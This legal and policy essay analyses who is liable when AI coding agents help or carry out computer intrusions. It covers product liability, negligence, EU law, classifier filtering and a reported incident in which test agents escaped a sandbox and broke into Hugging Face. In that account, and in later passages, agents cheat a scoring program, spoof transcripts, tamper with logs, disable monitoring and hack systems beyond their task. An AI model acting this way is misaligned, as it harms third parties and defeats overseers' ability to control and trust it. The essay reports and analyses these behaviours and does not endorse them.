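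A warning claim would not help the freight company, since the attacker would ignore any warning and the developer can't warn every business that somebody might attack. A manufacturing defect claim is more attractive because liability is strict. The developer trained the model to refuse requests like the attacker's, so the company could argue that a model that complies has departed from its intended design. But this category developed for faulty individual units, and every customer of the agent gets the same model. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), a case about a truck whose rear axle came loose, the Texas Supreme Court required proof of a specific departure from the manufacturer's specifications and held that a failure alone is not normally enough. The developer could also argue that occasional failures are part of the design, since it knows the model will sometimes fail to refuse.

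Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a middle course in which a case goes to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. This rule would suit an agent that broke into a network unasked better than one that carried out a request from a customer who lied. The freight company's best claim is therefore for a design defect, or for negligence in choosing the design.

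### Is a coding agent a product?

Product liability developed around tangible goods, and courts disagree about whether it covers software used over the internet. The leading ruling on AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by a mother whose teenage son, a heavy user of the Character.AI chatbot app, killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the Florida judge treated it as a product because the mother's allegations focused on specific design features, including the lack of age checks. The judge did not treat the ideas and expressions in the conversations as a product.

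One trial judge made the ruling at an early stage, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it, according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope or lead to so many lawsuits that they destroy the AI industry.

AI companies still dispute that product liability law covers their chatbots. In a group of lawsuits before a California court over psychological harm and suicides, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". It also denies that ChatGPT is a product in suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims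 Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The older social media cases don't settle the matter. In 2023 one California judge classed Facebook as a service, while a federal judge in the same state considered each feature of the platforms separately.

Under the feature-by-feature approach, the freight company would complain about the agent's filter and its loose sign-up checks, much as the mother in *Garcia* complained about missing age checks. The provider would reply that the harm came from the exploit, which is text the model wrote. That reply is weaker for an exploit than for a conversation, because a computer can run an exploit. In the encryption case *Junger v. Daley*, the court said that the First Amendment protects code but that judges should still weigh what the code can do.

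The provider could also raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defense. The law protects online services from claims over content that other people post, but the provider would have trouble using it because its own model wrote the exploit.

Liability may depend on where the agent runs. The harness is often software the customer installs, much like an ordinary product, while the model stays on the provider's server. Ramakrishnan lists several situations that product liability fits badly, including open-source release, private access and a developer's internal use of its own model. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, which applies to careless conduct whether or not the company sold a product. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

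States can also avoid the question by suing over false claims about safety, which they can prove without proving that ChatGPT is a product. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. But a similar lawsuit would do little for the freight company, because it never relied on the provider's advertising.

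### A stricter filter as the safer design

To prove a design defect, the company has to identify a reasonable alternative design. A change to the model itself is difficult to argue for. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know at a precise level why a generative model makes the choices it does. An expert could hardly testify that different training would have prevented a particular answer. A filter is easier to argue for because it is a separate component whose errors people can count.

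Courts compare the harm an alternative design would have prevented with its cost, including lost usefulness. As an invented example, suppose 100 break-ins a year succeed because of the agent, at $2 million each, and a stricter filter would stop 40 of them. The filter would also block 30 million more legitimate requests a year, each costing a programmer $2 worth of time. Exempting vetted security staff and maintainers would reduce that number to 10 million, and the vetting would cost $10 million a year.

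| Invented yearly figures | All blocked attackers give up | Half switch to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the filter prevents | $80 million | $40 million |
| Cost of the filter for everyone | $60 million | $60 million |
| Cost with an exemption for vetted users | $30 million | $30 million |

If blocked attackers give up, filtering everyone does more good than harm, and an agent without the filter looks defective. If half of them switch to another model, the same filter does more harm than good. Exempting vetted users makes the filter worthwhile in both cases, so the company's lawyers should propose a strict default with freer access for those users. OpenAI already offers vetted defenders a more permissive version, so the provider could not easily call this design impractical.

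It is unclear whether a court would consider attackers who respond to a filter by switching to a rival's agent. The Restatement refers to risks "posed by the product", and a filter reduces those risks even if the attackers do their damage with another agent. A judge concerned with total harm would want to know how many switched, which depends on how good the open-weight models are at the time.

The table also leaves out the flaws that programmers would have fixed with the agent's help. If delayed repairs caused ten more break-ins a year, the filter for everyone would cost another $20 million, which would cancel its advantage even if every blocked attacker gave up. Security staff could testify about the delays, but nobody can easily identify the break-ins that resulted. The harm to the freight company is much easier for a jury to see.

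Another difficulty is that, under the Restatement, courts judge a design as of the time of sale or distribution, and a provider may learn of a jailbreak only weeks later. That would be a good defence for downloaded software, but a remotely accessed agent is supplied to its users afresh every day, so the relevant date could arguably be the day of the attack. Anthropic took less than three weeks to put a tighter filter on Fable 5, which suggests how quickly a provider can respond. Under the federal rules of evidence, a victim can't use a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to prove that the fix was feasible if the provider denies that.

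### The attacker's own crime

Foreseeability is the easiest element for the company to prove. Misuse does not defeat a claim if the provider could foresee that general kind of misuse, and a provider that builds a filter against hacking has plainly foreseen hacking. In one of the Florida State suits, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that it should have warned people about one man, but it is less convincing against a claim that a product's design ignored a well-known risk.

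The provider would next argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation between its design and the loss. American courts often accept this argument when an independent criminal does the damage. Under an exception in the 1965 Restatement, however, a crime does not release a careless company from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct careless. A landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken, for example, can be liable to a tenant who is burgled. The freight company would argue that weak safeguards against hacking make the provider liable in the same way.

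*The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to argue that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation. It would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that a developer could not rely on it after setting weak safety standards. The proposal is sensible but awkward to apply to coding agents. The freight company's attacker just asked for a repair, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The provider would lose its defence under the proposal because the method was simple. But blocking repair requests would especially burden legitimate users, so a court might still find that the provider had no reasonable alternative.

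Lawsuits over a killing in Connecticut raise the same issue. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusion that his mother was a threat before he killed her. The complaint calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT", as quoted by Collins, O’Brien and Ortutay (2025). In a related federal suit, OpenAI asked the judge to halt the case because of the one in state court, and the judge refused, according to Courthouse News. The judge was deciding which court should hear the claims and did not rule on whether ChatGPT's design was defective or caused the death.

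Even if the attacker's crime does not break the chain of causation, the victim has to prove that a better filter would have prevented the break-in. Its ability to prove this depends on the attacker's skill. The 2025 espionage group could already build attack software, so a refusal would probably only have delayed it. The freight company's attacker had little skill, which makes the claim stronger, but the provider could still argue that an open-weight model would have written the same exploit. Causation will get harder to prove as those models improve.

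The company must also find out that the attacker used an agent, and whose. An exploit does not normally identify its author, and the provider's logs are useful only once somebody knows which provider to ask. If investigators recover the full record, *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests looking at who planned the work. It finds ordinary product liability suitable where the AI served purely as a tool. In one of its example cases, the developer is liable because the arrangement resembled hiring an independent contractor. A coding agent may act as a tool early in a session and choose its own next steps later, so a court using this approach would need the record of the whole session.

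All of this assumes that a human criminal gave the orders. California is suing OpenAI over an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from anyone outside the company.

### The economic-loss rule

Most hacking victims lose money, and American tort law often does not compensate people who lose only money. Under the economic-loss rule, a victim who has suffered no personal injury or property damage must usually rely on a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied the rule in 2025 when it dismissed a complaint against Apple. The freight company has no contract with the agent's provider, so it may have no claim for purely financial losses.

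The rule would probably exclude the company's lost sales, its consultants' fees and the cost of notifying customers about the stolen list. It may not exclude the loss of the deleted delivery records. In a lawsuit over a 2023 ransomware attack on Calvary Design Team, a robotics firm, a Massachusetts judge agreed that deleting valuable data is "destruction of property", as quoted in the case summary *Negligence* (2026). Calvary sued to recover the money it had paid to avoid losing its data permanently. The judge distinguished earlier cases in which thieves had copied data that the owners still held.

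If other courts follow that ruling, the freight company could claim for the deleted records but not for the copied list, though the theft of the list might cost it more. A company would also have no claim if a rival's spy copied its designs and deleted nothing, and a bank customer would have none if a thief used an agent to empty their account. The rule would end most hacking claims against an agent's provider, but a patient injured when an attack shut down a hospital's equipment could still claim.

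Courts do not apply the rule uniformly. In July 2025 a federal judge, also in Massachusetts, allowed negligence claims over data stolen through MOVEit, a file-transfer program with a security flaw (MLex, *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case*, 2025). The defendants were the program's maker, Progress Software, and companies that used it (Grande, *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*, 2025). Calvary sued its IT services firm and a cloud storage company (Rankiteo, *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*). The defendants in both cases were much closer to the break-in than an agent's provider would be.

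Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Under that rule, the freight company could claim for its lost sales if the jury considered writing the exploit comparable to a programmer's crime. The change would remove the biggest obstacle to the victim's claim. It would also greatly increase the maker's potential liability, since one popular agent could contribute to thousands of frauds.

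### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions in advance. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older versions of an agent stay under the old rules, but a substantial update after that date counts as a new product, so a provider that keeps improving its agent will soon come under the directive.

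The directive treats software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine (Council of the EU, 2024). A chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore not work under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants do not have to propose an alternative design, though a court would probably still want to hear what the provider could have done.

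These advantages would not help the freight company, because only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the directive. People can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property that they use only for work, and any data that they use for work, even if they also use it privately. Pure economic loss is not enough for a claim by itself.

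Suppose instead that an intruder uses the agent to attack a hosting company in Lyon and deletes a family's photographs. The parents could claim for the loss unless they could restore the photographs free of charge from a backup. If the intruder only copied the photographs, the parents would have no claim under the directive, though they might have one under privacy law.

The attacker's crime would be less of an obstacle than in the United States. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's act contributed to the damage. But the example in the directive's preamble is an intruder who exploits a vulnerability in the defective product itself. Here the vulnerable product is the hosting company's server, and the agent is the tool that attacked it. The parents would first have to persuade a court that an agent is defective because it helped to attack something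 else, and no court has ruled on that.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the provider refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions do not help a victim find out which agent the intruder used, and therefore which provider to sue.

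The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes a harness. It is less clear whether the exemption covers companies that publish model weights, since a firm may give the weights away to attract customers for its paid service, and a model's licence may contain restrictions that open-source licences don't allow. A claimant who can't reach a foreign manufacturer can claim against its importer or representative in the EU, but a user who downloads weights from a website has neither. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes responsible as a manufacturer. That would include a criminal who trains away a model's refusals and sells the result, though he may be hard to find.

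The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have been more useful to companies. It would have made fault-based claims easier for both companies and individuals by ordering disclosure and presuming a causal link in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The freight company would therefore have to sue under the ordinary fault rules of each member state.

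### Liability in place of a licence

Supporters of liability argue that the provider can test the agent before release, watch how customers use it and improve the filter for everyone at once, usually for less money than it would take millions of potential victims to protect themselves. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before anyone is harmed.

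Liability also spares officials from having to define a hacking tool, which the drafters of the export rules failed to do. A court does not have to decide whether a coding agent is "specially designed" for intrusion, only whether a better design would have prevented a particular break-in. The volunteer who gets a patch and a test file that triggers a crash from an agent never comes before a court, because the test harms nobody.

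Other parties can sometimes prevent harm at lower cost than the provider. The freight company may have left a known flaw unpatched for a year, and the maker of its login software may have introduced it. Juries in most American states can divide the blame among all of them, which is reasonable but makes cases longer and results harder to predict. Deciding liability after the fact also gives developers little guidance before release, and juries in different states may disagree about the same filter.

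The most serious objection is that liability would tend to make providers block too much, including work that defenders need. A hacked company can sue over an exploit the agent wrote, but a maintainer whose repair request the agent refused has no comparable claim. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about strict liability, which charges a developer for the harm its model does without crediting it for benefits to others. When an agent repairs a widely used program, everyone who runs it gains, but hardly any of them pays the provider. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a court can then weigh these benefits against the harm.

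Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* takes the opposite view. It would apply the strict liability rule used for activities such as blasting, where whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm however careful they were. That rule traditionally covers activities that few people carry out and that stay highly dangerous despite reasonable care. It fits coding agents badly because hundreds of millions of people use general models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict liability only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with liability capped and borne only by the developer.

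*Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when no record of the interaction exists. Better records would also help victims, but the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from making them. Ramakrishnan expects developers to investigate and disclose fewer risks if the results could become evidence against them. This matters because much of what the public knows about attacks with coding agents comes from the providers' own reports. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and that government or independent experts should check developers' work in advance.

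Some defendants will have no money. Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, went bankrupt in October 2026 after revenue problems and several lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Insurance could cover some of the damages such defendants can't pay, and insurers could offer lower premiums for better safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far. But a general liability policy typically covers bodily injury and physical damage, so it might not pay for the freight company's deleted records.

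Open-weight models leave victims with even fewer people to sue. Under the 1965 Restatement, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, and training away a model's refusals is a substantial change. The developer could still be negligent for releasing weights that anyone could easily alter. It would argue that defenders also need models they can run themselves, and a court would have to weigh that benefit. Companies that rent out altered models are easier to find, and many attackers will need such a company because the largest models are too big to run at home. But an attacker who runs a smaller model on a private machine leaves no provider to sue.

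## Who answers when an agent breaks in on its own

Export rules, criminal laws on hacking tools and lawsuits against providers mostly rest on the assumption that a person decides to attack a computer and uses an agent to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill, apparently without anyone telling them to, so it was not obvious that any person had committed the intrusion.

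### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could find and exploit vulnerabilities. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the agents in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet, and that it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents began to get out of the sandbox on 8 July. By 13 July they had taken credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. The prototype drove most of the attack. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

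METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR concluded that the apparent motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheated answers. In both METR's and OpenAI's accounts the agents wanted a better score, but OpenAI's puts more weight on a search for the test's solutions, which the agents had inferred might be on Hugging Face.

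The investigators had six days on site and took no payment. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs, so a court could not rely on the agents' own records without checking them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms for access" and wanted outside investigators to be as independent as American transport accident investigators.

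### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, even for its offences covering damage that an intruder causes recklessly or by accident. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The agents even gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against the company in November.

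Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that several law firms have told their clients that no court has decided how to find intent when a program causes an intrusion. A prosecutor might look for it in the behaviour of the agents, which pursued a goal for days and divided up the work. At least one agent declined to take part and described another agent's activity as malicious in its written reasoning, so the models could recognise what was going on. A court could treat this behaviour as a substitute for intent, but it would then have to explain why the intent belongs to OpenAI, since nobody can prosecute a model.

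The prosecutor could also look at OpenAI's staff. Before the break-in, they knew that agents in the tests had taken control of an internal service, and they restarted the tests anyway. That was probably not deliberate blindness, because they had investigated, blocked the route they had found and seem to have thought the problem was under control. The case against them would be much stronger if someone had watched the agents enter Hugging Face on 11 July and let the test continue.

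Hugging Face could sue under the Act as well as complain to the police, but it would still have to prove intent. It could not avoid this requirement by arguing that OpenAI built its models carelessly, because the Act rules out claims for negligent software design.

### Why an employer's responsibility fits badly

An employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful and had forbidden them. Suppose OpenAI had hired 1,200 human testers and 700 of them had broken into Hugging Face to find out how their work would be marked. Hugging Face would argue that the testers did it to get their job done, OpenAI would reply that they had acted on their own, and a judge would have plenty of earlier cases to consult.

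The comparison fails for software because an employer's responsibility depends on a wrong by the employee, who has a duty and a state of mind and can be sued directly. A model has no legal duties, so it commits no wrong that the law could attribute to the company. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the break-in is OpenAI's own act, and the victim must show that OpenAI itself was at fault.

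To decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's act, courts usually ask whether the employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer. That test gives an odd result here, because the agents were pursuing a score that OpenAI had set, but by methods that made the score useless to OpenAI.

Judges could still extend the rule by analogy. An employer pays because it profits from the work and controls how people do it, and both reasons apply to a company that runs agents. To decide what counts as an agent's wrong, a court could adopt Ramakrishnan's proposal to send a case to a jury if the model behaved much as a human criminal would. The Hugging Face agents would probably meet that standard, but an agent that deleted the wrong folder would not.

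### Negligence in running the test

Negligence depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, so it doesn't matter that nobody wanted the break-in. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own report. In May, agents in training runs left one another messages and reached the internet against the rules, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, blocked the known route and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

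OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The second admission may do more damage in court, because a victim has to name a precaution the company could have taken, and this one already existed. OpenAI could answer that it had to switch safeguards off to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove filters that make a model refuse, but a poor one to remove a monitor that only raises an alarm.

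OpenAI might also argue that it could not have expected an attack on another company, because none of its tests had led to one. That argument is hard to sustain after 5 July. By either side's account, OpenAI also learned of the attack only days after it had ended. The company says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day, while the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

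Hugging Face may find it harder to prove loss than fault. The economic-loss rule, which was an obstacle for the freight company, could also bar Hugging Face from recovering the cost of investigating and cleaning up, particularly if the agents copied data without destroying any.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The strict liability rule for blasting fits ordinary coding agents badly because it covers only uncommon activities, and many people use these agents. Few companies test the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safeguards off, so that activity may be uncommon enough. But under the American Law Institute's current summary of the rule, strict liability would apply only if such a test also created a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

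Tech Policy Press uses the Hugging Face case as its main example of a risk that no company can fully remove. It suggests that the law might make a hosting provider and a model's user jointly liable for harm from testing or using the model, so that the victim could collect full damages from either.

The physical harm requirement is a serious obstacle to strict liability, since stolen code does not qualify, though agents that escaped into a hospital's equipment could cause harm that does. Evidence of carelessness is another obstacle. If a monitor that OpenAI already owned would have caught the attack, then reasonable care removes much of the danger, and testing is risky but not abnormally dangerous in the legal sense. A victim may plead both strict liability and negligence, but proof of one tends to weaken the other.

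That could change if monitors stop working. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If careful companies keep losing control of their tests, the case for strict liability will be much stronger than it was in July.

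### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly something that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither is a hacking law, and a state can prove a claim under either without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

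California Attorney General Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of deceiving the public by saying that it tested models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

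He wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, and the surrender of profits from the risky practices. He also wants each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay a $2,500 penalty for every violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe $400,000 together. If it counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the state says the agents took against Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. The injunction probably matters more to a company of OpenAI's size, since a judge could end up supervising how it tests models.

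OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models, meaning models that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, which partly supports him (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). But his reply may hurt OpenAI in court, because a hazard known across the industry is easier to foresee.

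OpenAI has better arguments on the nuisance claim. The attack harmed a few organisations and not the general public, so Bonta has to rely largely on the risk of future incidents. OpenAI will point to the controls it has added since the attack. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, but only until 1 October.

Bonta used general statutes partly because California's new law on frontier AI did not help. That law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says that OpenAI answered mainly with blog posts, other public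 material and redacted messages. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from the company. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

The campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so these groups may struggle to get past the first hearing.

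### When a customer's agent goes too far

OpenAI built the model, chose the task and owned the machines the agents ran on. With a commercial product, the provider and the customer divide these roles. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Nothing reported suggests that he wanted a break-in, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent. His defence would be much weaker if he learned how the agent had done it and then sent the agent back for next week's class.

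Permission can also depend on whose account the agent uses. On 5 August, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in claiming that agents made by the company Perplexity broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by covertly entering private Amazon customer accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, Independent Tribune notes, so the ruling offers little protection to an agent that enters a stranger's account.

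Suppose the volunteer with the picture program turns off the setting that makes the agent ask before it runs a command, and tells it to find an image that causes the crash. The agent finds one on a stranger's private server and breaks in to copy it. The stranger could argue that the volunteer was careless to let the agent run unsupervised, but few hobbyists would expect a repair request to lead to a break-in, and the volunteer has never seen the provider's incident logs. The provider has seen them and can add a check for every customer at once, so it seems the more natural defendant, whether the claim is for negligence or for a defective product. A business that runs hundreds of agents with access to its systems is closer to OpenAI's position, because it can afford to monitor them and should keep up with reported incidents.

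The stranger never agreed to the provider's terms of service, so those terms will not settle the matter between them, and the stranger can sue both the provider and the volunteer. Such terms usually make customers responsible for how they use the product and limit what the provider owes them, which might stop the volunteer from recovering anything from the provider.

### Calling the agent an intrusion tool

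If the law had classed OpenAI's models as intrusion tools before July, the break-in would probably still have happened. A company that tests a model on its own machines in its own country exports nothing unless it releases controlled technology to foreign staff, and License Exception ACE allows most such releases. The offences of making or supplying hacking tools depend on what the maker intends or believes, and OpenAI was trying to measure a danger. Customer vetting would not have applied because no customer was involved.

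Labeling coding agents as intrusion tools would mainly have affected the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the guardrails that OpenAI says would have detected the attack. Most rules on supply would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI never meant to supply it to anyone.

In court, the label might have helped Hugging Face a little, since a company can hardly call a product's danger unexpected when the product is officially classed as dangerous. But OpenAI already had reason to expect the danger, because it was deliberately testing its models' ability to hack and had found the agents in control of one of its own services three days before they reached the internet. A duty to halt a test whenever agents start working outside their sandbox would have had more effect than any label, because it would have applied on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the test continue.

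## Vetting users and filtering requests

No customer was behind the Hugging Face break-in, but most misuse of coding agents will come from account holders. A provider can restrict what they do with the model without taking it off the market. It can block dangerous requests, reserve the model's full attack ability for users it has vetted, or try to keep the model from learning to attack. Blocking requests and vetting users work only while the model stays on the provider's servers.

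### How a classifier blocks a request

Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a session and stop the model from responding if they detect potential harm. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic set it up to tell users when a request is blocked and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which answers instead.

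Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware and hiding from antivirus software, which Anthropic thinks help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, breaking into systems and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block it because legitimate and harmful requests differ only in who the user is and whether they have authorisation. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction. Benign use, such as debugging or patching a known flaw, is meant to pass.

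The picture-file repair involves several of these categories. Debugging the crash is benign, looking for an unknown memory error is low-risk dual use, and turning the crash into attack code is high-risk. The oversized test file is harder to classify because it is an exploit by CERT/CC's definition but also a normal part of a repair.

Anthropic also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find. It reasons that if many models can find a flaw, letting Fable 5 find and fix it does more good than harm. The downside is that the public model doesn't help defenders with the flaws they are least likely to find another way. The restriction should also loosen as rival models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched Mythos 5 on the British test ranges, so Anthropic's reasoning suggests that it should be blocking less than it did in July.

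### The safety margin

Classifiers sometimes allow harmful requests and block harmless ones, so Anthropic sets them to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifier can get answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway, and Anthropic classes the technique that Amazon reported as this minor kind of jailbreak. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that making a model completely resistant is probably impossible.

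After the June order, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts to use one known technique. A programmer would care more about how many ordinary requests it stops. Anthropic acknowledged that this number had risen, but gave no figure when it announced the change.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, as are the three groups of a million requests below.

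| Invented group of 1,000,000 requests | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 99 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Security work, 1 in 1,000 harmful | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| Exploit writing by strangers, 1 in 10 harmful | 99,000 | 18,000 | 85% |

For security work, the filter stops about twenty harmless requests for every harmful one. That could still be worthwhile, since preventing one break-in may justify many interruptions, but only if the blocked attacker doesn't just switch to another model.

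Coding agents make the false alarms more noticeable because one instruction can lead to hundreds of model calls. If the classifier checked 100 calls separately and made its mistakes at random, it would block at least one call in 87% of harmless sessions. Real mistakes cluster around security topics, so most programmers would see fewer blocks than this and security staff would see more.

Repetition also helps attackers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider therefore has to watch accounts as well as single requests. Irregular suggests looking at a user's history, since a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques is more worrying than a researcher with a long record of defensive work. It also suggests refusing to write exploits for flaws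 published in the last few days while allowing them for old flaws that most people have patched. Besides simply allowing or refusing a request, a provider can allow it and monitor it, allow it once the user proves their identity, or refuse it and monitor what the user does next.

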